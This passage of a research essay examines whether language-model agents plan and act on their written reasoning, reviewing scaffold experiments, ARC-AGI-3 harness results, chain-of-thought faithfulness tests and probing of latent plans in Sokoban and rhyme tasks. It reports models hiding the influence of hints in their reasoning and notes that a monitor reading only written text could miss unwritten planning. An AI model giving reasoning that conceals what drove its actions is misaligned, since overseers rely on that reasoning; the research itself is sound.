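The improvement seems to come from avoiding early mistakes. The experimenters identified traps, which are first moves that looked good locally but led to a dead end or a much longer route. The greedy agent chose a trap 55.6% of the time, beam search 71.9%, and FLARE 17.8%. After a first mistake, the greedy agent still reached the right answer in 5.4% of cases and FLARE in 29.7%. When the experimenters forced every agent to start with a correct move, the differences in performance disappeared, and when they forced every agent into a trap, all of them failed. These interventions are stronger evidence than the accuracy figures because they change only the first move.

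The "greedy" condition is less informative about chain of thought. Wang and colleagues present it as reasoning, but they programmed the agent to take the action with the highest immediate score, regardless of what the model could have worked out by reasoning about the whole route. The experiment therefore shows that lookahead beats greedy choice, but not how lookahead compares with a model that reasons freely before it chooses.

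The search also had a reliable simulator. For every question, the researchers supplied part of the graph, guaranteed to contain a route to the answer, and the program could follow any link to see where it led. An agent on a live website may be unable to learn what a "confirm order" button does without placing the order. On ALFWorld, which lacks those guarantees, FLARE with GPT-4o mini still had a success rate of 77.8%, compared with 61.3% for ReAct. A similar tree search that committed to its whole plan reached 73.5%, so replanning after each move appears to account for part of the gain.

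### ARC-AGI-3 with two setups

A scaffold can also make a large difference to one of the strongest current models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human baseline, not just on how many games it finishes. The *Results* table from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's announcement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

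ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a standard setup that carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts a long conversation so the model can keep using its earlier work. It doesn't add a planner, and the model, the games and the available actions are the same.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller results for the previous version of the model. Depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed, GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", the adapted setup raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If the model did no hidden reasoning at that setting, the adapted setup had none to preserve, so its better handling of long conversations must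 explain that rise.

Extra computation can't explain the improvement, because the adapted setup used less. On the games that GPT-6 Astra solved with both setups, it needed 49% fewer tokens in total with the adapted one. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, where the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

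OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different comparisons. As Zhu and colleagues argue, a score on a long task describes a model together with its memory policy unless every model gets the same policy. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with the same kind of adaptation, so the 99.9% also needed the better model.

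Planning still plays a part in these results. The adapted setup preserves a model's reasoning between turns, and that reasoning can include a plan, so the setup may help the model keep to its own plans. Astra also made plans on the standard setup. In its notes for one game, it listed, in order, the changes it would make to two mechanisms before making them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only judges the next step. In a third setup, where it could run code, Astra wrote its own search algorithms and planners, including a maze solver that it extended when moving guards appeared. Because Astra wrote these planners itself, it is hard to separate the model from the planning component, and ARC Prize treats such scores as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

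### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

In Liu's results, the choice of scaffolding mattered less with Claude Haiku than with the 8B model, mostly because unnecessary components did less harm. The best additions gave no benefit over tools alone at 8B, a gain of 0.072 at 70B, and almost none with Haiku, so their benefit didn't fall steadily as models improved. The 70B and Haiku figures each come from a single seed, and the three models differ in more than size.

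FLARE's gains over greedy choice were larger with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama 8B on CWQ, but smaller on GrailQA. On CWQ, the gain rose from 11.2 points to 15.4 with one of the two frameworks and from 8.1 to 10.2 with the other. On GrailQA, it fell from 9.2 to 7.6 with the first framework and from 16.5 to 12.8 with the second. The greedy baseline prevents a stronger model from looking ahead on its own, which may keep the gap artificially wide. A reasoning model with the same view of the graph might benefit less from the search.

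On ARC-AGI-3, the difference between the two setups fell from 37.2 points with GPT-6 Astra to 29.7 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The adapted scores were already at or near the maximum, so the gap could only shrink as the standard score rose. Better models have replaced some of what a scaffold provides. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the standard setup than GPT-5.6 Sol did on the adapted one, although they played different sets of games. But a model can't recover an observation that the scaffold has deleted, so improvements to the scaffold's memory may still help after instructions to plan no longer do.

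Elaborate scaffolds still seem to help smaller open models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard of a competition without internet access. The agent tests hypotheses about a game with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder credits many complementary choices, including further training of the model, rather than any single component, so we can't tell from the score what planning alone contributed. Record-keeping also doesn't always help, as most of Huang and colleagues' models did no better with a scratchpad than with chain of thought.

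### Planning, attempts and computation

The experiments that best isolate the effect of planning gave the baseline some of the same help. Shinn and colleagues gave it extra attempts, and Yao and colleagues gave it the same actions. Wang and colleagues accounted for computation by plotting accuracy against total tokens. The greedy agent hardly improved with a larger budget, and beam search and shallow lookahead levelled off at lower accuracy than FLARE. FLARE's own accuracy depended on its budget and on how well the search used that budget. The full version scored 74.9% using about 21,000 tokens. Without the step that narrows down the candidate actions, it scored 69.5% with 15,000 tokens and needed 61,000 to reach 75.4%.

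Premise 1 therefore holds for search when early mistakes do serious harm to the final result and a program can safely try out the consequences of actions. It doesn't hold in general for an instruction to plan, and the largest recent gain from a scaffold came from giving a model a memory of its own work. FLARE still needs to be compared with a current reasoning model that has the same graph and the same number of tokens, and can reason about the whole route before it moves. If the two did equally well, the search program would only make explicit what the model can do in its own reasoning. If FLARE did better, an experimenter could test whether the gain depends on foreseeing consequences by replacing its simulated outcomes with random ones while keeping the number of model calls the same.

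## Whether agents act on the reasoning and plans they write

A household agent might write that it will look for a mug on the countertop, and then walk there. The sentence may have caused the move, or the model may have favoured the countertop before it wrote anything, and that preference may have produced both the sentence and the move. A record of the run would look the same in either case. Premise 2, that the system selects actions in light of the goal and the plan it has written, is true only if a different plan would have led to different actions.

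### Two ways to test faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer or action. One test adds something to the prompt that might change the model's answer, then checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which a model first answers a multiple-choice question unaided. The experimenters then repeat the question, preceded by a hint that favors a random option the model didn't choose, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and experimenters usually count the chain of thought as unfaithful if it leaves the hint out.

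*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that irrelevant features of a prompt could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, also often failed to mention hints that had swayed them. For some kinds of hint, they acknowledged the influence as little as 25% of the time.

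These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint tests on open reasoning models from several families and scored the same reasoning in two ways. A language model judge rated 69.7% of the cases faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and another model rated 82.6% faithful. On hints that test whether a model defers to somebody's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points.

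Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can still affect the answer. The hint might bias each written step slightly, until the argument leads to the hinted answer and the model gives that answer because of the argument. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and notes that a model may mention a hint that had no influence, for example when it checks its finished answer against the hint. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues suggest having the model continue many times from different points in its reasoning to find where the hint takes effect. The hint test shows whether the reasoning fully explains the answer, but premise 2 requires only that the reasoning be one of the answer's causes.

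A more direct test changes the reasoning itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler, and checked whether the answer changed. *Project Ariadne* (2026) adapts the idea to agents. In slightly simplified notation, the new answer is

a* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, s*ₖ₊₁, …, s*ₙ),

where q is the task, s′ₖ is a thought written to contradict the original thought at step k, and the starred thoughts are ones the agent writes afresh afterwards. If a* differs from the original answer, and rerunning the agent without the change would not have produced the difference, the thought mattered. If the answer stays the same, the agent may have ignored the thought, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

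Reasoning models often recover when their written reasoning is altered. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing or deleting one step rarely had a meaningful effect, because the other steps contained enough to reach the right answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), inserting random text often made the reasoning more than 50% longer, even when the final answer was still correct. The extra length suggests that the models were dealing with the inserted text rather than ignoring it.

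Some reasoning steps seem to have no effect on the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced a class of steps that looked unnecessary with text of the same length from other problems. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing a neighbouring or random step instead lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

### Tasks that can't be done without reasoning

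Models can answer many multiple-choice questions in a single pass, so a chain of thought contributes little to those answers. Reasoning is more likely to cause the action when a single pass isn't enough. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built such a task in *Computation, Not Memory*.

Their agent manages a small file system. It has to archive every unlocked log file and must never touch a locked one. It is occasionally told that a file's lock has switched, but not whether the file is now locked, so it has to work that out from the history. For example, a file that started unlocked and has switched once is now locked. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted directly, and in 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned first.

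To find out whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions and changed only what came before the command. The share of Qwen3-8B's attempts that broke the rule was:

| Text before the command | Attempts that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47% |
| Reasoning written for a different run | 82% |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32% |
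| The model's own reasoning | 6% |

Extra text alone made little difference. Even with a correct table, the model broke the rule in about a third of its attempts, so the reasoning must have done more than recover the facts. It also seems to have connected them to what the rule allowed.

The most informative experiment swapped reasoning between two histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given reasoning written for the history in which the file was unlocked. Changing the actual history while keeping the reasoning the same altered the move in at most two pairs. The newer Qwen3.5-9B gave similar results. However, when the file's lock had switched once during the history, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. The result therefore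 depends on both the model and the task.

Okcu and colleagues found a similar effect in the maze with the key and the door. They gave GPT-OSS-20B the prompt from one decision and the opening part of its reasoning from another, and made it choose a move immediately. On average, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from that prompt. Adding a single sentence in favour of the model's second choice could also make it switch to that move. This always worked when the model gave a probability below 0.7 to the move it would otherwise have made, but only 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95.

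The same study shows that not all of the reasoning contributes to the choice. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. They found that its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. When the text announced a decision, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier. But in the first tenth of the reasoning, the move it would eventually make had an average probability of only 0.35, compared with 0.25 for guessing, so the model had seldom settled on a move before it began reasoning. It seems to have chosen during the first half and spent much of the second half elaborating.

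The swaps might have changed decisions because the model copied a phrase such as "turn right" without following the argument around it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), which also found that replacing an agent's reasoning changed its decisions, raises this possibility, and Mouseli and Moayedi's results don't rule it out. When they edited only the statements about locks, the move changed in just one pair, perhaps because the rest of the reasoning still named the old move. But copying can't fully explain the maze results, because the probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 to 0.92 even before the reasoning first named a move as its decision.

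### When following the text defeats the goal

An agent that does whatever its reasoning recommends isn't necessarily pursuing a goal. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave a model 400 choices between two actions in the household game ALFWorld and inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The model followed the argument 81.75% of the time before it was trained to evaluate actions, and 28.25% of the time afterward. By the standard of the replacement test, the inserted reasoning influenced the trained model less, but that model was the better candidate for goal-directedness because it more often rejected an argument that would have led it away from the task.

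Old notes can mislead an agent in the same way. Mouseli and Moayedi set up 75 decisions in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and an announcement then reported that its lock had switched. Acting without fresh reasoning, the model moved the newly locked file 31 times when its notes were still in the prompt and 10 times when they weren't, so the notes clearly influenced its actions for the worse. When the model had the notes but also reasoned afresh, the number fell from 31 to 21. Premise 2 therefore requires both that the text influence the agent and that the agent stop following it when it no longer serves the goal.

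### Plans that somebody else supplies

An agent can follow some parts of a plan and ignore others. Li, Ning and Kong (2026) show in *The Default Trap* how deleting the plan to see what changes can mislead. They studied agents that could usefully read either of two records first, such as two customer orders. They wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which record came first, and compared how agents behaved with each plan and with no plan.

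In one set of retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna read A first 90.9% of the time with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Deleting the A-first plan changed its choice by only 6.0 percentage points, which makes the plan look almost idle. Replacing it with the B-first plan changed the choice by 90.6 points. The two figures differ because the agent already favoured A:

90.6 = (90.9 − 84.9) + (84.9 − 0.3).

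This default preference for A depended on the order of the records in the account list. In a separate set of retail tasks, Luna without a plan read A first in 96.7% of runs, but in none when the list was reversed. With either order, the supplied plan still determined which record it read.

The plans changed the agents' first action, but when the agents went on to finish their tasks, the plans had no clear effect on how many retail and airline tasks they completed. This is unsurprising, since either reading order was acceptable. An experiment can therefore find no change in success even though the plan changed what the agent did. The first action is also a modest test of planning, because on many of these tasks a single sentence naming the priority worked about as well as a full plan.

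Coding agents show what happens over a longer run. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix bugs. The standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it, and validate the patch. Their measure of plan adherence combines the share of planned phases that appear (C), the share that first appear in the right order (O), and a score that falls when the agent adds other phases (F):

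adherence = (C × O × F)^(1/3).

One agent reproduced the bug at step 1, began navigating at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. It covered all four phases, so C = 1, but only three were in the right order, so O = 0.75. If it did nothing outside the plan, F = 1 and its adherence is 0.91.

Removing the plan lowered the success of all four models, especially DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan less closely than the others. Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan can guide an agent that doesn't follow it properly, perhaps by keeping it from settling on a fix too soon. The DeepSeek-R1 result calls for some caution because small changes to the plan could disrupt that model for other reasons. When the researchers deleted only the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 produced badly formatted commands in 349 runs.

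Repeating the plan every five steps improved all four models' success, which suggests that the plan's influence had been fading. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B's internal activations with and without the plan in the prompt, keeping the actions and observations the same. The difference shrank by a factor of 4.1 between the first action after the plan and the second. Some of that decline may be harmless, because by the second action the prompt also contains the first, which can itself point towards the next step.

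Even when an agent follows a plan closely, the plan may not have caused its actions. Without any plan, Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order. It had presumably learned the routine in training, and the standard plan happened to describe it.

### Plans that agents declare for themselves

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, by Oota, Herrera and colleagues, tested plans that the models wrote themselves. The experimenters compared three arrangements. The first was an ordinary ReAct loop. In the second, the model chose a type of plan and wrote one, and the same loop then ran with the plan in its prompt. In the third, a program enforced the structure of the plan with one of four executors:

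- The predefined executor follows a fixed list of steps.
- The sequential executor carries out one step at a time and can revise the remaining ones.
- The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
- The search executor carries out up to four competing plans, each from a fresh start, and has a judge model pick the most promising run.

They ran three models on ALFWorld, on real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, and on website tasks from Mind2Web and WebArena. The table shows the percentage of tasks each arrangement completed, averaged over repeated runs. "Best enforced" is the executor that did best when they used it for every task. The last column shows how often the loop with a declared plan carried out the planned steps in order.

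| Benchmark | Model | ReAct loop | Loop with declared plan | Best enforced | Order kept in loop with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 91.8 (search) | 27.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 79.6 (search) | 23.7 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 60.0 (hierarchical) | 21.5 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 44.2 (hierarchical) | 25.4 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 33.0 (hierarchical) | 23.5 |
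| SWE-bench | Gemma 4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 29.0 (hierarchical) | 12.1 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.7 (search) | 44.6 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 (search) | 36.1 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma 4 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 (predefined) | 28.2 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 58.0 (search) | 67.9 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 57.7 (search) | 42.2 |
| WebArena | Gemma 4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 37.8 (hierarchical) | 61.4 |

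Declaring a plan barely changed how often the agent succeeded. The largest difference in either direction was 4.4 percentage points, and the agent did slightly worse with a plan in six of the twelve comparisons.

The agents also often departed from what they had written. Outside WebArena, they followed the declared order in only 12% to 45% of runs. On ALFWorld, they followed 36.5% to 49.6% of plans with four or five steps, but only 4.8% to 21.4% of plans with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because a single missed step fails the test. An agent with an 85% chance of carrying out each step in order would follow 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans. The actual decline was steeper, and the agents followed almost none of their plans with eight to ten steps.

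These percentages are rough. A rule-based program matched each planned step to the agent's actions, allowing extra actions in between, so an agent that planned to take a mug from the countertop could look on two countertops before finding it and still count as following its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs. The program's agreement with them was only 0.31 and 0.34 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other hardly any better, at 0.35, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as keeping to a plan.

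Better-looking plans didn't reliably lead to better results either. A judge model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. Within each arrangement, the correlation between this score and success never exceeded 0.181, so the score explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. DeepSeek-V4's plans in the ordinary loop scored 2.84 on average but led to success only about half the time. However, most plans scored close to the maximum, which limits how strongly the scores could correlate with success.

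### Why enforcing the plan helped

The enforced executors did much better on several benchmarks, but they changed more than adherence to the plan. The search executor tried 3.35 plans per task on average, so the experimenters also ran the ordinary loop three times and had the same judge choose a run. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek-V4's success from 44.0% to 52.6%, far below its 91.8% with search. Even if the judge had always picked a successful run when there was one, the loop would have reached only 60.0%. On SWE-bench, however, three ordinary runs did slightly better than search for both models tested.

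The predefined executor comes closest to isolating the effect of holding an agent to one plan, although it wrote its own plans rather than reusing the loop's. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 48.0% of tasks in the loop with a declared plan and 55.6% with the predefined executor. Qwen3.6 rose only from 54.0% to 55.0%, while Gemma 4 rose from 15.3% to 51.5%. For the two stronger models, most of the improvement therefore came from what the other executors added, such as subgoals, workers and competing plans.

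The executor that fixed the most bugs on SWE-bench rarely finished its plans. In the run for which the experimenters measured completion, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical executor planned an average of 13.7 steps per task, completed 2.0 of them, and finished the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks. It made more model calls and generated more text than the ordinary loop. Dividing up the problem may have helped even though most of the steps went undone, or the extra computation may have helped by itself.

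The models also showed little sign of choosing a type of plan to suit the task. DeepSeek-V4 completed 72.1% of the ALFWorld tasks when its own choice determined the executor. It would have completed about 74.5% if the same choices had been shuffled at random among the tasks. Enforcing a plan can make it govern the actions, but the program is then partly responsible for the plan being followed, which bears on premise 4.

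### Idle plans and revised plans

Oota and colleagues treat an agent's departure from its declared plan as a gap between declaration and execution. The agent may have written the plan only because the prompt asked for one, and then ignored it. Or it may have used the plan until it learned something new, and then changed course to reach the same goal. For example, an agent that planned to take a mug from the countertop should abandon that plan if the mug turns out to be in a cabinet.

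Some departures from the plan look sensible. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, but followed the plan more closely when it was hard. When the researchers told the agents to patch the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced it first. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that agents prioritize working effectively over following the prescribed order. But Devstral-small worked in the same order when it had no plan, so it may have been following a habit from training.

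Changing direction can also do harm. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) found diverging thoughts in 34 of 40 runs by the coding agent OpenHands. These changes sometimes freed the agent from an unproductive loop, but at other times they led it away from a promising approach.

When an agent departs from its plan, an explanation can help show whether it revised the plan or ignored it. Under the scoring instructions in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which Oota and colleagues adapted, the judge considers whether the agent replanned and whether it explained the changes. This is useful for finding runs to study, but the explanation is also text the agent wrote, and it may not have caused the agent's actions any more than the plan did.

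An experiment could distinguish between the two readings by changing both the plan and the situation. Suppose an agent has to put a clean mug in a coffee machine. The mug is equally likely to be on the countertop or a shelf, and the agent writes a plan to search the countertop, wash the mug in the sink and take it to the machine. In some runs, the experimenter swaps "countertop" and "shelf" in the plan, as Li and colleagues did with their two records. In others, the plan stays the same, but when the agent picks up the mug, the game reports that it is already clean. The results would fall into four groups.

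| | Skips washing a clean mug | Washes it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the plan changes where it looks first | It uses the plan and revises it to suit the goal | It follows the plan as a script |
| Swapping the plan changes nothing | The plan is idle, but the agent may pursue the goal without it | The plan is idle, and the agent probably acts from habit |

Only the top left result would support premise 2. Changing only the situation couldn't distinguish the top left agent from the bottom left one, because both skip the washing.

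The experiment would need controls. An agent that washes a clean mug may have missed the report, so the experimenter should ask a separate copy of the agent whether the mug is clean. The experimenter should also run each version several times, since Li and colleagues found that repeating an identical prompt changed the outcome in up to 18% of cases. Some of the swaps should concern later steps, such as which of two sinks to use when the mug is dirty, because a plan that decides the agent's first move may no longer influence the tenth.

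## Goals and plans inside the network

An agent that ignores its written plan, or writes no reasoning at all, may still be pursuing its goal, because the network could be working out a route without writing it down. To find out, researchers have to examine what the network computes between reading the task and producing a move.

### Reading information and testing its use

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network turns every token into a new list of numbers, called activations. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning model from the maze experiments, the list for one token at one layer has 2,880 numbers. Nobody can make sense of such a list by looking at it, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations and predicts something about the situation, such as which way the agent will move. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score for each possible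 answer k,

score(k) = w_k · h + b_k,

where h is the list of activations, w_k is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer, and b_k is a constant. The answer with the highest score is the prediction.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, although counting in twos requires no plan. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations.

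To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene on its activations. They can steer the network by adding a vector to its activations, patch it by replacing some activations with those from another run, or set some of them to zero. If the network was using the information, its behaviour should change as the researchers predicted. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the same information may remain elsewhere in the network.

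### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The clearest evidence of an unwritten plan comes from a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and produces no text. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, without giving it a simulator of the game or a search program. It runs through its three layers three times before each move and keeps its activations from one move to the next.

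In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Each prediction used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given the contents of the board instead, so the network had computed information about the agent's future moves that the board doesn't directly show.

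The team then used the probes' weights to change the agent's plan. In 200 levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector pointing along the long route to that route's first square. With these edits, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Vectors of similar size from untrained probes worked in about 30% of cases. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the trained vectors worked in 56% to 81% of cases and the untrained ones in 4% to 32%.

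The decoded plan also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move. During training, the network began to solve more levels when given such pauses at about the time its plans became readable.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also trained other probes and compared how well each predicted the future with how often an edit based on it changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The prediction score below, F1, measures both how well a probe finds the right cases and how well it avoids false alarms. The "best case" column counts an edit as successful if it worked for at least one alternative direction or choice.

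| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (%) | Successful edits, average (%) | Successful edits, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box predicted the future fairly well, but edits based on it rarely changed anything. Without the edits, this probe would have looked like nearly as good evidence of a plan as the probe for box directions.

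However, the low figures reflect a weakness of the probe, which was a poor way to edit information that the network does use. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each of which holds one value for every square, and found that 59 mark routes directly. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe.

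Erasing what the route channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network builds a route from short segments. Some weights start segments at the boxes and the targets, and others extend them one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values that spread back along a blocked segment and erase it, so a different route can form. Where two segments conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. With the extending weights multiplied by 1.4, the agent solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

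Researchers disagree about whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues say it resembles a search from both ends at once, and they show levels in which the agent gives up a blocked route for a longer one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used the word only for a process that compares several plans by their predicted value. They couldn't find any such values in the network and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search. The suppression of weaker segments described in the later study is a kind of competition between routes, but it doesn't obviously depend on predicted value.

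Under either description, the network's moves depend on where the targets are, because the targets are among the places it builds its routes from. No planning component supplied this goal structure. But the network has only ever had one kind of goal, while a language-model agent has to get its goal from the prompt.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models can also prepare for words they haven't written. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it arrived at the rhyme, they used a second network that approximates the model's computation with features, each usually active for one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had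 written any of the second line.

The experimenters then altered these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". When they injected "green" or "rabbit" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time, and the words before it often changed to fit it. A line about stacks of books became "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". In the carrot couplet, the edit affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. The team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tool missed some of the features.

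The change in the earlier words matters because it separates planning from merely having the ending available. Hanna and Ameisen count something as a plan only if it causes both the later word (forward planning) and the words that prepare for it (backward planning). Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" rather than "a" before "accountant". Of five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an". Switching off the features for "accountant" made the right article less likely, and amplifying them fivefold corrected many of the examples that models had got wrong.

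Couplets gave a weaker result. Steering the larger Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme changed the final word fairly often, but the words before it generally fit the new rhyme no better than those in the original line.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, were more positive after testing 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. To turn a rhyme for "wing" into a rhyme for "light", they computed

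s = 1.5 × (mean activation for lines ending in -ight − mean activation for lines ending in -ing)

and added s at a single token at the end of the first line. Gemma 2 9B had originally written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the edit, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The team then removed the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the last word again. It supplied the new rhyme for edited lines about as often as it supplied the old rhyme for unedited ones, so the edit had changed the approach to the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

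Some of the disagreement comes from where researchers intervene. In most of Maar and colleagues' models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. That word carries the rhyming sound whether or not the model has planned anything, so steering there may just change the sound the model later rhymes with. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this by patching activations. Their probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. But when they replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of its completions, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did. Those two models didn't use the rhyme information at the line break, although patching the rhyming word itself worked in both.

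Other models may not plan the rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no evidence that Gemma-2-2B planned its ending to the carrot couplet, "a crunchy habit". The model seems to have improvised it from the sounds and themes of the text so far.

A language model can therefore plan without writing the plan down, but the plans in these experiments cover one line of verse or less, and some models do the same tasks without planning. Hanna and Ameisen found stronger signs of planning in larger models, as did Maar and colleagues, but all the models in both studies are well behind the best current ones. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a monitor that reads only what a model writes could miss such planning.

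### What the maze agent represents

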